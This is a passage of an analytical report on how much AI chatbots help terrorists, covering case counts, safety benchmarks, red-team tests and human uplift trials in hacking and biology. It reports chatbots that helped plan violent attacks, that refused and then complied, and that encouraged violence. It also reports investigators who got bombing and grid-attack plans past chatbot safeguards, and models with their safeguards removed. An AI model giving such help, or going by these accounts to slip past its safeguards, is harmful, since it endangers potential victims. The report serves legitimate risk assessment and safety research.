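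ASIS International puts deaths in the conflict, including people killed by all sides, at about 43,000 since the early 2000s, or roughly 1,700 a year if spread evenly over 25 years. If AI raised the yearly toll by a hypothetical 5 percent, about 85 more people would die each year. Juelich's study can't show whether the actual increase is higher, lower or zero.

### Why experts disagree about the record

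In September 2025, Wells reviewed the public cases and found none where AI seemed to provide abilities that would have been hard to get otherwise. He cited the Las Vegas, Pirkkala and New York subway bomb cases as examples of AI supporting violence, but noted that at least two of the three might not count as terrorism. He called terrorists' use of AI largely experimental and found it hard to argue that it had transformed anything.

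Wells also compared terrorists with organised criminals, who adopted AI faster and gained more from it, especially in fraud. He suggested that terrorists may find their existing methods good enough. He doubted that a lack of resources explained the difference, since many AI tools are free and easy to use.

Jonathan Hall, the UK's independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, was even more sceptical. In an annual report summarised in Computer Weekly's *Terrorist potential of generative AI ‘purely theoretical’*, he wrote that the absence of attacks enabled by generative AI could suggest "the whole issue is overblown". He expected any gains to be incremental and to matter more to lone attackers than to organised groups.

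Others emphasise how quickly the number of cases is growing. *AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025* (Broekaert and Webber, 2025) reports a notable rise that year in attackers using AI to plan, research and prepare. ICCT has identified at least 11 terrorist and extremist plots involving generative AI in Europe and North America since the start of 2025. Tech Against Terrorism (2026) has the largest count, with more than 30 public cases documented worldwide. Its director, Adam Hadley, quoted in WaterISAC's *CTC Sentinel* (2026), says that in these cases AI "served as an operational assistant in a real plot or attack", and that they involved at least 11 tools and were linked to more than 70 deaths.

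Much of this disagreement comes from mixing up the grades. Wells asked whether AI had supplied something attackers would have struggled to get elsewhere, while the trackers mostly count whether it assisted them. All 30 cases could be genuine even if AI only substituted for other sources of help in most of them. Hadley's phrase "operational assistant" rules out people who merely had a chatbot account, but an assistant can be very helpful without being hard to replace.

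Wells's test is too strict in one respect, because information that is easy for an intelligence analyst to find may be hard for a distracted 16-year-old to find. Hadley similarly told DW that a determined person will eventually find most information, but that AI lets people who lacked time, resources or ability get further, and faster. Even so, nobody has shown that any of the individual attackers in the table would have given up without a chatbot.

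Juelich's study is the bigger challenge to the sceptics. Wells's judgement of the public cases he wrote about still looks right, but much of the use Juelich later documented had already happened out of public view when he wrote. Her findings also count against Hall's expectation that lone attackers would gain most. An organised group can train specialists and apply what they learn across many operations, and its commanders can use an AI's answer the same week.

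### Counting deaths and counting causes

Tech Against Terrorism links its cases to more than 70 deaths, but this doesn't show that AI caused them. The January 2025 fire in Pacific Palisades, Los Angeles, is an even more striking example than New Orleans. It destroyed much of the neighborhood and killed 12 people. DW reports that the man suspected of starting it had used ChatGPT to generate images of burning cities and had asked it about legal responsibility for a fire caused by a dropped cigarette. Even if he is guilty, neither request would have helped him start a fire, but a count based on use alone would still include the 12 deaths.

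A few attacks can also account for much of the death toll. The bombing in Delhi and the shooting in Tumbler Ridge killed at least 20 people between them. If the tracker includes both, they account for more than a quarter of its deaths, and deciding whether AI mattered in those two would change the total more than deciding the same for most of the other cases combined.

A rising number of cases involving AI doesn't show that AI is making attacks more common either. Suppose 200 people plan attacks each year, and the share who use chatbots rises from 5 to 25 percent because chatbot use is growing across the population. Cases involving AI would then rise from 10 to 50 without plots becoming more common or deadlier. Wells expects AI to feature more often in investigations partly for this reason. The terrorism researcher Rueben Dass told DW that he expects many more attacks that involve AI, but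 not necessarily more attacks overall.

To show that AI changed the outcome of a case, investigators would need to find that the attacker was stuck, that the chatbot provided what was missing and that the attacker used it. They would also need some reason to think the attack would otherwise have failed or done less harm. The public evidence on individual attackers doesn't meet that standard in any of the seven cases, partly because the standard is hard to meet. The lack of proof is therefore not strong evidence that AI made no difference.

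Even if AI had caused all seventy deaths, they would equal little more than 1 percent of the 5,582 terrorism deaths that the Institute for Economics & Peace counted worldwide in 2025 alone. But seventy isn't an upper limit, because a total that low can't include many of Boko Haram's killings.

### Why court records come late and miss cases

Prosecutions provide some of the best evidence of what attackers asked AI, but they take time. Chail was sentenced nearly two years after his arrest, and Indian investigators filed their charge sheet six months after the Delhi bombing. The public record of AI use therefore describes older models and safeguards, and any review of it will miss the newest cases.

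Many cases never reach a criminal trial. The attackers in New Orleans, Las Vegas, Palm Springs and Tumbler Ridge all died. Prosecutors disclosed the Palm Springs bomber's use of a chatbot only because they were charging someone else. If he had worked alone, the public might never have learned of it. Courts also often restrict information about defendants under 18, who make up a growing share of terrorism suspects. According to Cook, minors were about a third of the suspects arrested in Europe in 2025.

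When there is a trial, prosecutors have to prove what the defendant did but rarely where the defendant learned it, so they may leave out a chatbot if the weapon and a confession are enough. DW notes that security agencies often don't disclose how plotters used AI. Some models run on a person's own computer, so no company has a record of the conversation. In northeastern Nigeria, the evidence came from a researcher's interviews with people who had left the group rather than from a court's examination of their laptops.

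Other errors exaggerate AI's role. A suspect can overstate it, and journalists have more reason to report that a suspect used a chatbot than that he used a library book. Talker News' *Is ChatGPT to blame for doomsday dude building a bomb?* (2026) named ChatGPT in the headline of a story about a self-described survivalist whose homemade bomb forced the evacuation of 80 properties. It is unclear whether he planned to attack anyone, so trackers might disagree about whether to include him. Investigators who now check phones for chatbot conversations will also find use that earlier investigators would have missed, which makes the rise since 2024 look steeper than it was.

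The count of cases is probably still too low overall, because many obstacles keep AI use out of public view. The count of deaths AI caused may not be too low by the same proportion, since most of the missing cases may be substitution, like most of the known ones. The record also leaves out most people who abandoned a plot after a chatbot refused to help or talked them out of it, because people who never attack seldom appear in court files.

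## What tests of AI models show about help with simple attacks

Researchers can pose as attackers to learn what a chatbot would tell them, rather than wait for a court case to reveal it. In two sets of tests published in 2026, AI models gave some form of help in about a third of their responses in one set and about three quarters in the other. These figures don't necessarily measure uplift, because a test of an AI model can measure three different things.

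*Willingness* is whether the model answers a harmful request or refuses it. Measuring it needs only a list of questions and someone to grade the replies. *Added information* is what the answer contains beyond what the same person could have found with a search engine. A model that tells someone which shops sell kitchen knives is willing but adds no information. *Uplift in use* is how much better people perform with the model than without it. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) use the term "human uplift studies" for experiments that measure this. These studies are typically randomised controlled trials, in which researchers randomly assign who gets to use AI.

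Only measuring uplift in use shows how much AI changes an attack's chance of success, because people can misread a good answer, distrust it or lack the skill to act on it. Tests of willingness and added information are still useful, mainly for ruling out uplift, since a model that refuses every request provides none.

### A benchmark for terrorist misuse

On 1 July 2026 Tech Against Terrorism published the Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark, a standard set of questions based on how terrorists use AI. According to Tech Against Terrorism's *AI Terrorism Blind Spot* (2026), it is the first benchmark built specifically for this kind of misuse. The researchers put single questions in English to 27 models and asked no follow-ups. The models refused outright in 57 percent of cases. In another 15 percent they began with a refusal and then supplied the content anyway. About a third of all responses gave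 usable help beyond what a web search easily finds. (Gabriel Weimann and colleagues had run tests of a similar kind in 2023, on models that companies have since replaced.)

Tech Against Terrorism describes the benchmark as almost 2,500 questions, while DW reports more than 2,300 and says 32 percent of the answers were usable. A figure in the 2,400s would fit both descriptions. The total covers all 27 models, so each gave about 90 responses. Those responses covered 26 of the roughly 150 kinds of misuse that Tech Against Terrorism has listed, so each model answered only three or four questions on each kind. That is enough for a rough overall average, but not for ranking models on a single kind of misuse.

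The comparison with web search makes this benchmark more informative than a count of refusals. For each question, the researchers had an AI agent run equivalent searches and collect what a competent person could find in a similar amount of time. They then graded how far the model's answer went beyond that. About 43 percent of responses were not full refusals, but only 32 percent gave usable help, so about a quarter of the answers models gave added little to what the search had found.

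Grading against a competent searcher understates how much the model would help a careless or impatient plotter, who would find less than the agent did. The comparison also can't measure whether anyone would have understood the answer or managed to use it.

The figure of one third is an average over 27 models, and people use some of them far more than others, so it is not the chance that a typical user gets help. Twenty-three of the models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run them, and only four are closed. Two had been modified to remove their safeguards, and they complied with 89 and 100 percent of requests. If every model received the same number of questions and everything those two provided was usable, the other 25 would average about 27 percent, compared with 32 percent for all 27. Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, and Anthropic's Claude did best.

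Tech Against Terrorism calls its result a conservative floor, because a persistent user who asked follow-up questions could get more. This is reasonable for how readily models answer and how much information they add. But the result isn't necessarily a floor for how much the answers would help someone in practice, which could be close to zero even when many answers are usable.

### Which subjects models refuse

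Models do not refuse harmful requests consistently. They refused about 80 percent of requests about explosives but only about a third of those about blades, improvised chemical weapons and obtaining firearms. They complied with roughly two thirds of requests about planning and about avoiding detection.

Developers seem to have concentrated on the most recognisable dangers, whether conventional or exotic. Models refused most requests about explosives, which are conventional, but they refused requests about improvised chemical weapons, which are exotic, no more often than requests about knives. These results do not fit well with the complaint that companies guard against exotic weapons and neglect conventional ones. Tech Against Terrorism urges developers to extend refusals beyond "the most recognisable threats".

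A low refusal rate also matters less where the help adds less to an attacker's chance of success. In the earlier invented example, perfect help added 400 successes per 1,000 attempts when it was for a fairly hard step and 25 when it was for an easy one. Suppose a model gives that help 20 percent of the time for the hard step, as with explosives, and 67 percent of the time for the easy one, as with knives. It would then add about 80 successes through the hard step and 17 through the easy one. The gap would widen if attackers kept trying until they got an answer, because refusals were blocking more of the help with the hard step.

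Another drawback of refusing more questions about knives is that nearly everyone who asks them has a harmless purpose, such as cooking, camping or writing a crime novel. To stop attackers without turning these people away, a developer has to make the model detect signs of harmful intent, which questions about knives seldom contain.

In October 2026 Tech Against Terrorism extended its testing to more than 130 models and hundreds of requests. According to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*, three in five models failed. A model failed if it scored below 90 out of 100 or gave even one complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject. A model that gave such an answer once in every 200 requests would have about a 78 percent chance of failing a test with 300 requests on those subjects. Such a strict rule makes sense for a product with millions of users,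 but the failure rate is not the share of requests that succeed.

The results also depend on which models were tested. Kitson (2026), in *Almost two-thirds of AI systems fail terrorism-related safety tests*, reports that the sample included models with their safeguards removed and that all of these failed. One small Meta model scored 97 in its original form and about 3 once modified. The researchers found no evidence that extremist organisations were using such modified models, apart from one extremist chatbot. The failures are therefore stronger evidence that this help is available than that attackers are getting it.

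### Chatbots that miss the warning signs

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, ran a test that was closer to an ordinary conversation. Its researchers and CNN's investigations unit posed as users with an apparent interest in violence and questioned ten popular chatbots in November and December 2025. Cueto, in *Most AI chatbots aid in planning violent attacks*, reports that they ran 18 scenarios, posing as minors in some, and analysed 720 responses. According to Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful*, the scenarios reflected real attacks in the United States and Europe, including school shootings and stabbings. This makes the study more relevant to simple attacks than most safety tests are.

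Eight of the ten chatbots helped in more than half of their responses. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reports that the ten chatbots helped in about 75 percent of responses on average, with Meta AI at 97 percent and Perplexity at 100 percent. Claude discouraged violence in 76 percent of its responses and was the only chatbot to do so consistently. Character.AI, which offers conversations with invented characters, encouraged violence seven times.

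This average is more than twice the share of usable answers in the Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark, but the two figures don't conflict, because the benchmark counted help only if it went beyond a web search, while the Center and CNN also counted help that a search might have given. According to Engadget, ChatGPT offered campus maps to a user who had asked about school violence. Many schools and universities publish such maps, so the chatbot probably added very little information, but it failed to recognise that this user shouldn't have one.

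The study is best read as a test of that kind of judgement. Gizmodo quotes a reply in which a chatbot listed the user's earlier questions, including some about revenge on bullies and school stabbings, then declined to say where to buy knives and listed places to get help. A shop assistant who heard only the last question would have had no reason to hesitate. A chatbot that takes the earlier conversation into account can therefore be less useful to an attacker than an ordinary search, and might occasionally talk someone out of an attack. The headline figure of 75 percent reflects the help chatbots gave but doesn't account for any attacks they discouraged.

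IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests* quotes Imran Ahmed, who runs the Center, warning that chatbots can very quickly turn "a vague violent impulse" into something a person could act on. The researchers showed that the chatbots would supply the details. But they did not study real users with violent impulses, so they could not show that anyone's impulse would have become a plan, or that it would have faded without the chatbot.

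Gizmodo thought the findings looked limited in scope and statistical rigour. The Center for Countering Digital Hate also campaigns on them, citing the research in its petition *AI companies must stop putting people at risk*. Neither point is a reason to doubt the transcripts, but the chatbots have changed since late 2025. Meta and Microsoft said they had made fixes, and Google and OpenAI said they had introduced new models.

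### "It's already online"

The usual objection to all these tests is that attackers can find the information without AI. Rueben Dass and other experts told DW that a would-be terrorist can fairly easily find material on bombs or 3D-printed guns elsewhere on the internet. Yuri Neves, the research manager at Moonshot, said that many discussions are about whether AI gives people something they couldn't otherwise get, and whether that makes a real difference.

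The objection is strong against a test that measures only whether a model is willing to help, but weaker against the Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark, which was designed to exclude what a search would find. Tech Against Terrorism reports that 15 of the 27 models gave at least one answer about explosives or exotic weapons that went beyond public information. One answer is a low bar, and the figure doesn't separate explosives from exotic weapons. The objection still largely holds for knife and vehicle attacks, because they require so little knowledge.

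People who reject the objection usually argue that a model does more than retrieve information. They say it can also adapt general material to one person's circumstances, answer follow-up questions when something goes wrong, and encourage the person to continue. Each claim needs its own evidence, since a model could do one of these things well and the others badly.

The best evidence on adapting information comes from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress. In spring 2026, its investigators tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok and obtained plans for two bombings and two attacks on the electrical grid, each in less than 12 hours. All four chatbots' safeguards responded at some point, but none stopped the investigators from obtaining the plans. GAO acknowledges in *Artificial Intelligence* that the information "wasn't new", but is concerned that the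 chatbots combined it into viable plans within hours rather than weeks or months. The investigators checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts.

This is more serious than a bad answer to a single question, because putting the pieces together is a large part of planning. But in Raw Story's *Chatbots tricked into plotting mass-casualty bombings as guardrails fail* (2026), the companies respond that GAO had no control group to show whether a search engine would have produced the same material. Without one, "weeks or months" is a judgement rather than a measurement. The investigators also tested each chatbot only once, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026), and the companies say they have since improved their safeguards. GAO notes that the time needed depends on the topic and the user's experience.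 Its investigators may have been faster than an isolated teenager, and a more experienced bomb-maker might have needed no help.

Even if GAO is right about the time saved, saving time matters for long projects but hardly at all for impulsive attacks. GAO tested help with bombs and attacks on the electrical grid, which take substantial planning, so its tests provide little evidence about rammings or stabbings.

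Neither GAO nor the benchmark isolated the value of follow-up questions, which is central to Adam Hadley's contrast between a manual and a coach. A coach is most valuable to someone stuck halfway through a task. The benchmark used single questions, which exclude coaching by design. GAO's investigators had longer exchanges, but they were only collecting plans, not building anything, so they never had to ask why something hadn't worked.

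A chatbot's encouragement isn't information, so the fact that information is already online is no reason to discount it. The Christchurch Call Foundation, which grew out of the 2019 attacks on two mosques in New Zealand, built a test called Elevate to examine such encouragement. In *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?* (Jankowicz, 2026), the foundation's adviser Mackenzie Rice explains that most earlier work on AI and extremism concentrated on practical help such as attack planning. Elevate puts 11 chatbots through conversations in which a user either looks for information about an extremist idea or expresses a grievance. Human judges then decide whether the chatbot escalated the conversation, for example by endorsing an ideological claim or introducing one itself.

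A chatbot fails a conversation if most judges fail it. Rice says the judges often disagreed about what counts as harm, which is hard to avoid when the user hasn't mentioned an attack. The test also records only what the chatbot says, not what happens to the user. A chatbot that agrees with an angry person may make them angrier, or it may let them vent and move on. This is probably the most important gap in the evidence on simple attacks, because a lack of resolve is the main barrier to them.

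Dass told DW that AI may give an attacker more information faster, but that an attack's success depends on many things and is unlikely to come purely from AI. Hadley expects AI to help less able people get further. Both are predicting how much AI will help attackers in practice, and we can't tell from chatbot transcripts who is right.

### A trial with a control group

RAND, an American research organisation, has run the kind of experiment that could settle how much AI helps with simple attacks, but it tested hacking instead. The UK's AI Security Institute commissioned the trial to find out how much AI helps attackers who are not experts. RAND gave 157 people a series of practice hacking challenges between September 2025 and January 2026 (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*). Half could use leading AI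 models of the time, and half worked without AI. Each of the three main challenges was a complete attack with several steps.

Novices with AI completed the easiest attack 18 percentage points more often than novices without it. For people with a technical background, the gap was only 5 points. Nearly everyone failed the harder attacks, with or without AI. Most of the differences were not statistically significant, so chance could plausibly have produced them. If half the participants were novices, each group would have had only about 39 of them. With groups that small, the margin of error on the gap can exceed 20 points.

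With that caution, the pattern resembles the earlier model of attacks as chains of steps. The technical participants presumably had less to gain on the easiest attack because more of them could already do it. On the harder attacks, AI could not get people through every step, so help with some steps rarely led to success. People gained the most when the task was difficult for them but within reach.

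AI helped novices most with the easiest attack in the trial, but this does not show that it helps most with simple violence. Even the easiest attack required breaking into a computer system, which few people know how to do, whereas nearly everyone already has the skills for a vehicle ramming. That attack is a better stand-in for a plot of middling difficulty, such as one involving a homemade bomb, than for the simplest attacks.

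Novices gained most from AI on the first questions in each challenge. Aguirre and colleagues suggest that it gave them both basic skills and the motivation to carry on. There is little other experimental evidence that AI keeps people from giving up. The study's volunteers had nothing to fear from persisting, so the effect may not hold for someone preparing a crime.

The trial also shows why a refusal is hard to interpret outside a real task. Half of the participants with AI had at least one request refused, and 40 percent of those participants needed three or more follow-ups. Refusals often only delayed participants, but a test that stops at the first refusal would count the safeguard as successful. A delay still has some value if it wastes an attacker's time.

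These results were soon out of date. Some of the same researchers gave the challenges to AI agents available in April 2026 (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*). The agents did the work themselves with little guidance and solved every challenge in under an hour, including those that people had failed with a chatbot's advice. The total cost was less than $20.

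That jump would not carry over fully to physical violence. An agent can carry out every step of a hacking attack because it all happens on computers, but a person would still have to do the physical work of a bombing. Still, the follow-up shows that a trial's finding of little uplift applies to the models it tested and may be out of date by the time it is published.

### What a trial on conventional violence could measure

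The best-known trials of human uplift concern hacking and laboratory biology. There may be no published trial that compares people planning conventional violence with and without AI. Researchers would have good reason to avoid one, because it would involve training volunteers to plan murders and could produce workable plans.

An ethical trial could use harmless tasks that involve the same barriers. To measure help with planning, researchers could ask small groups to organise a legal event with a fixed budget and a deadline. To measure help with practical skill, they could ask people to repair an unfamiliar machine using a manual in a language they can't read, which resembles the problem Brobst imagined for militants with a captured gun. Some participants would have AI, and the others would have search engines and manuals. Researchers could also record who gave up, and when, to test whether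 AI makes people more persistent.

Measuring resolve would be harder, since nobody could ethically try to make volunteers violent. Researchers could ask people about a real but minor grievance, such as a dispute with a landlord, and compare their anger after talking to a chatbot, writing in a diary or doing neither. That could show whether chatbots tend to inflame or calm people. But it would be only weak evidence about violence, because being angry at a landlord is very different from being willing to attack strangers.

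Stand-in tasks cannot reproduce the fear of arrest, the difficulty of getting a weapon or the stress of using it. Trials that use them would therefore measure help with only part of an attack. The measured gain would be an upper limit on the gain in an attack's chance of success only if every other step stayed the same.

The size of the effect also affects how many people a trial needs. The table shows roughly how many people, divided equally between two groups, would give a trial an 80 percent chance of detecting a given improvement at the usual threshold for statistical significance.

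| Success rate without AI | Success rate with AI | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 160 |
| 50% | 60% | 770 |
| 47.5% | 50% | 12,500 |

A trial the size of RAND's could detect the improvement in the top row if researchers analysed all participants together. The bottom row is the earlier invented example in which AI perfects an easy step. Detecting that improvement would take 12,500 people, more than anyone is likely to recruit. A smaller trial on such a task would probably find nothing significant whether or not AI helped. Researchers would learn more from moderately difficult tasks, where the effect could be large enough to detect and where AI could most increase an attack's chance of success.

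## When rare catastrophic attacks outweigh common simple ones

According to premise 5, many small increases in common attacks add up to more harm than a small increase in the chance of a catastrophe. This depends on how many people the catastrophe would kill and how much AI raises its probability. Nobody knows either number well, but simple arithmetic shows how large they would have to be for the catastrophic risk to outweigh the common attacks.

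### The break-even point

The numbers in this example are invented. People attempt 100 conventional attacks a year, half succeed, and each success kills five people, which makes 250 deaths. AI raises that toll by 10 percent, so 25 more people die each year. Suppose AI also makes an exotic attack more likely. The expected deaths it adds in that way are the increase in the attack's yearly probability times the number of people it would kill. The two effects are equal when

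**increase in yearly probability = 25 ÷ deaths in the exotic attack**

| Deaths in one exotic attack | Increase that matches 25 conventional deaths a year |
|---|---|
| 20 | 1.25 extra attacks a year |
| 1,000 | 1 in 40 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 400 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 4,000 |
| 1 million | 1 in 40,000 |
| 10 million | 1 in 400,000 |

An exotic attack that would kill a million people outweighs the conventional deaths if AI raises its yearly probability by more than 1 in 40,000. If the attack would kill 20 people, AI would have to cause more than one extra attack a year.

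The Institute for Economics & Peace counted 5,582 terrorism deaths worldwide in 2025. If AI raised that number by 10 percent, 558 more people would die each year. AI would cause the same expected number of deaths by adding about 1 in 1,800 to the yearly chance of an attack that kills a million people. The 10 percent assumption favors putting conventional attacks first, because nobody has shown that AI has had so large an effect. Even under that assumption, anyone who puts them first has to be confident that AI adds less than 1 in 1,800 to the chance of the larger attack. It is hard to see what evidence could justify that confidence while AI models improve every few months.

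### One label for very different weapons

The first and last rows of the table could both describe an exotic weapon, which is a problem for any argument about exotic weapons in general. Walsh (2024) points out in *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI* that biological agents, unlike chemical ones, can multiply and pass from person to person. A contagious disease can therefore harm people who were nowhere near the attack, so the number present doesn't limit the toll.

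Most exotic weapons resemble bombs in this respect. Anthrax rarely spreads between people, and a device that scatters radioactive material mainly endangers those close to it. The Tokyo subway attack killed 12 to 14 people, so AI would have to cause about two more attacks like it every year to add 25 deaths a year. Chemical weapons look worse if we count injuries, but if we count only deaths, they belong near the top of the table.

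A nuclear bomb could kill as many people as a serious epidemic, but building one requires highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which a chatbot can't supply. AI therefore probably changes the risk of a nuclear attack much less than the potential death toll would suggest.

A contagious weapon could also kill very few people, because an outbreak may die out early. Walsh notes that the toll depends on the disease, the public health response and how people behave. Contagion makes a huge toll possible, but the expected toll is an average that includes attacks that fail to spread.

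The argument for prioritizing exotic weapons therefore applies mostly to contagious ones. Brobst observes that bombs have often killed more people than the worst chemical terrorist attack. That is a good reason to rank bombs alongside chemical weapons, but it has almost no bearing on engineered diseases.

### What a short record leaves out

In *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events*, Clauset, Young and Gleditsch (2007) found that the number of people killed per terrorist attack since 1968 roughly follows a power law. This distribution is heavy-tailed, meaning that very large attacks are rare but much less rare than a bell curve would suggest. Most everyday quantities, by contrast, cluster around an average, as height does, where nobody is ten times as tall as the average adult.

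In a power law, the chance that an attack kills at least *x* people is proportional to *x* raised to a fixed negative power. For terrorism that power is about −1.4, so attacks ten times as deadly are about 25 times as rare. Among attacks that kill at least ten people, about 1 in 630 would kill a thousand or more, but those few would account for about 16 percent of the deaths. An average death toll calculated from a period without such an attack would be too low.

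The attacks of September 11, 2001 killed nearly six times as many people as the next largest attack in the data. Yet *Estimating the Historical and Future Probabilities of Large Terrorist Events* (Clauset and Woodard, 2013) estimated the chance of at least one attack that large between 1968 and 2007 at 11 to 35 percent. Data ending in 1998 gave similar results. At that time, the average attack and the previous record gave little warning of an attack that large, but the pattern of smaller attacks already showed that one was possible.

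Rare, large attacks matter when assessing conventional weapons as well as exotic ones. If AI raised the yearly chance of a conventional attack that kills 3,000 people by one percentage point, it would add 30 expected deaths a year, more than the 25 in the invented example. Much of AI's effect on conventional violence could therefore come through a rare, well-organised plot, which would not appear in the yearly counts until it happened.

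But the power law for terrorism doesn't by itself make million-death attacks the largest source of expected deaths. Attacks ten times as deadly are 25 times as rare, so each tenfold step up in size contributes only about 40 percent as many deaths as the step below. Suppose 100 attacks a year kill at least ten people. If the pattern held up to a million deaths, an attack that large would happen about once every 100,000 years, for an average of ten deaths a year. Even that estimate is probably too high for guns and bombs, which can only kill people within reach.

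The deadliest attacks would account for most of the average death toll if attacks ten times as deadly were less than ten times as rare. In *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, Cirillo and Taleb (2020) found this pattern in past epidemics. A deliberate epidemic might behave differently from these natural ones, but the finding suggests that deaths from disease and deaths from bombings follow different patterns, so we can't estimate the risk of one from the record of the other.

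A short record is especially misleading for rare catastrophic attacks. If an attack that killed a million people had a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, there would be a 95 percent chance of seeing none in 50 years. If none occurred, the recorded average would be zero deaths a year, even though the expected toll was 1,000. The absence of any such attack so far rules out a high probability but is compatible with every probability that matters for the break-even calculation.

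### How much AI helps with biological weapons

Early experiments found little evidence that AI helped people plan biological attacks. RAND's *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) had 15 small teams of researchers play would-be attackers and spend up to seven weeks writing plans. Four teams had only the internet, and the others also had one of two AI models from 2023. Experts in biology and security scored the plans and found no statistically significant difference between those written with and without AI. With only four teams working without AI, the study could have detected only a very large effect. Mouton and colleagues thought differences between the teams probably mattered much more than access to AI.

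Results on paper tasks have changed since then. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists a trial in which Claude Opus 4, released in 2025, had an uplift ratio of 2.53. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found the largest recent effect, reported in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. They gave 57 biology novices difficult problems to solve at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the hardest. Novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that experts had also taken.

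The AI models alone often did even better, so the novices were not using all the help available to them. About 90 percent of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. Some participants had experience testing AI models, which may make them better than the average novice at getting answers.

Making a weapon takes laboratory work as well as solving problems at a computer, and the largest public trial of laboratory work found that AI had a much smaller effect. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks in a fully equipped lab to work alone on tasks modelled on making a virus. Of those with AI, 5.2 percent completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6 percent of those with only the internet, a difference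 that was not statistically significant. Refusals are unlikely to explain the result, because the models ran without the safety classifiers that usually block dangerous requests.

The participants with AI got further before they failed. More of them completed 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, which fits the idea that AI helps people persist. Hong and colleagues' best estimate was that AI made success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, but the uncertainty ranged from slightly less likely to 2.6 times as likely. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

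One explanation is that the novices lacked tacit knowledge. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the transcripts and notebooks and found that wrong advice was also to blame. In one task, 56 participants with AI seemed to have asked for the right materials, but only 12 succeeded, which suggested that poor lab technique was the problem. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used both the right materials and the right method. So up to 41 percent of those with a workable plan had succeeded, about twice the share that the original count implied.

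Rodriguez and colleagues also report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes they found. Repeating the trial with current models might therefore show more uplift, though some participants who received bad advice would probably have failed at the practical work anyway.

RAND's position has changed considerably since its 2024 result. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments rely too heavily on tacit knowledge as a barrier and that models from 2024 could already guide a motivated user. They base this on conversations with three models and on past cases, not on a controlled experiment. In one case, a Norwegian extremist managed the difficult chemistry needed for a conventional bomb without AI. This shows that a determined person can sometimes acquire practical skill alone, but it supports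 worry about AI and bombs at least as much as worry about AI and biology.

SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, takes a similar view in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026), which calls inexperience in the lab a weak safeguard. In the laboratory trial's comparison group, five of 76 novices finished the core sequence without AI or training, which lends this view some support. But a real attacker would also have to find a laboratory, obtain the materials and avoid detection, which the novices did not have to do.

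Two other findings affect how far these trials generalise. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more than novices because they can ask better questions and judge the answers, so a trial of novices could miss the people who benefit most. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which a developer compared help from its new model and a competitor's. The difference was not statistically significant, and the trial could not have measured how much AI adds in total because both groups had AI.

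AI now gives large gains on written biological tasks, but its effects on laboratory work in mid-2025 were small and uncertain. Nobody has published a comparable laboratory trial of the latest models. In August 2026, the lead author on a RAND report about safeguards told Axios that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed" (*A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, 2026).

### From skills to expected deaths

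A trial measures what people can do, but the break-even calculation requires a yearly probability. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) tries to convert such measurements into a yearly probability for a person or very small group who wants to start an epidemic. He wrote the report for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) and also co-authored the laboratory trial.

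Righetti identifies three technical barriers that now make such an attack very unlikely. The attacker has to identify a virus that could cause an epidemic, learn to make it in a laboratory, and plan the attack without being stopped. He then asks what would happen if AI lowered the second and third barriers by enabling an extra 10 percent of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and by helping to produce plans that a panel of experts would judge satisfactory.

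If AI did both and nobody added safeguards, Righetti estimates that the yearly chance of an epidemic from such an attack would rise from 0.15 percent to 1.0 percent. Expected deaths would rise from about 2,000 a year to 14,000 (range 1,200 to 305,000). The increase of 12,000 is about 21 times the 558 deaths that a 10 percent rise in terrorism would add. AI would have to more than triple terrorism deaths worldwide to match that increase.

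These estimates describe what would happen if AI reached the thresholds, not what it does now. In the laboratory trial, the margin of error ranged from the AI group doing about 10 percentage points worse than the other group to doing 7 points better. This suggests that mid-2025 models fell short of a 10-point gain, at least for novices with eight weeks to learn. But if there is a 10 percent chance that current or forthcoming models produce that gain, the expected increase is about 1,200 deaths a year, twice the conventional benchmark.

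The weakest part of the estimate is probably the number of people who would try. In Righetti's model, AI multiplies the number of people able to carry out such an attack by 11, from about 89,000 to 981,000. Most of the people added are science graduates, and he assumes that about one in 17 million of them would try in a given year. That rate seems high compared with how often people plan attacks of any kind. Zoschak and Keneally counted 74 attacks and plots in the United States in 2025, or about one for every 4.6 million people, so Righetti's rate for starting an epidemic is about a quarter of the American rate for planning any attack.

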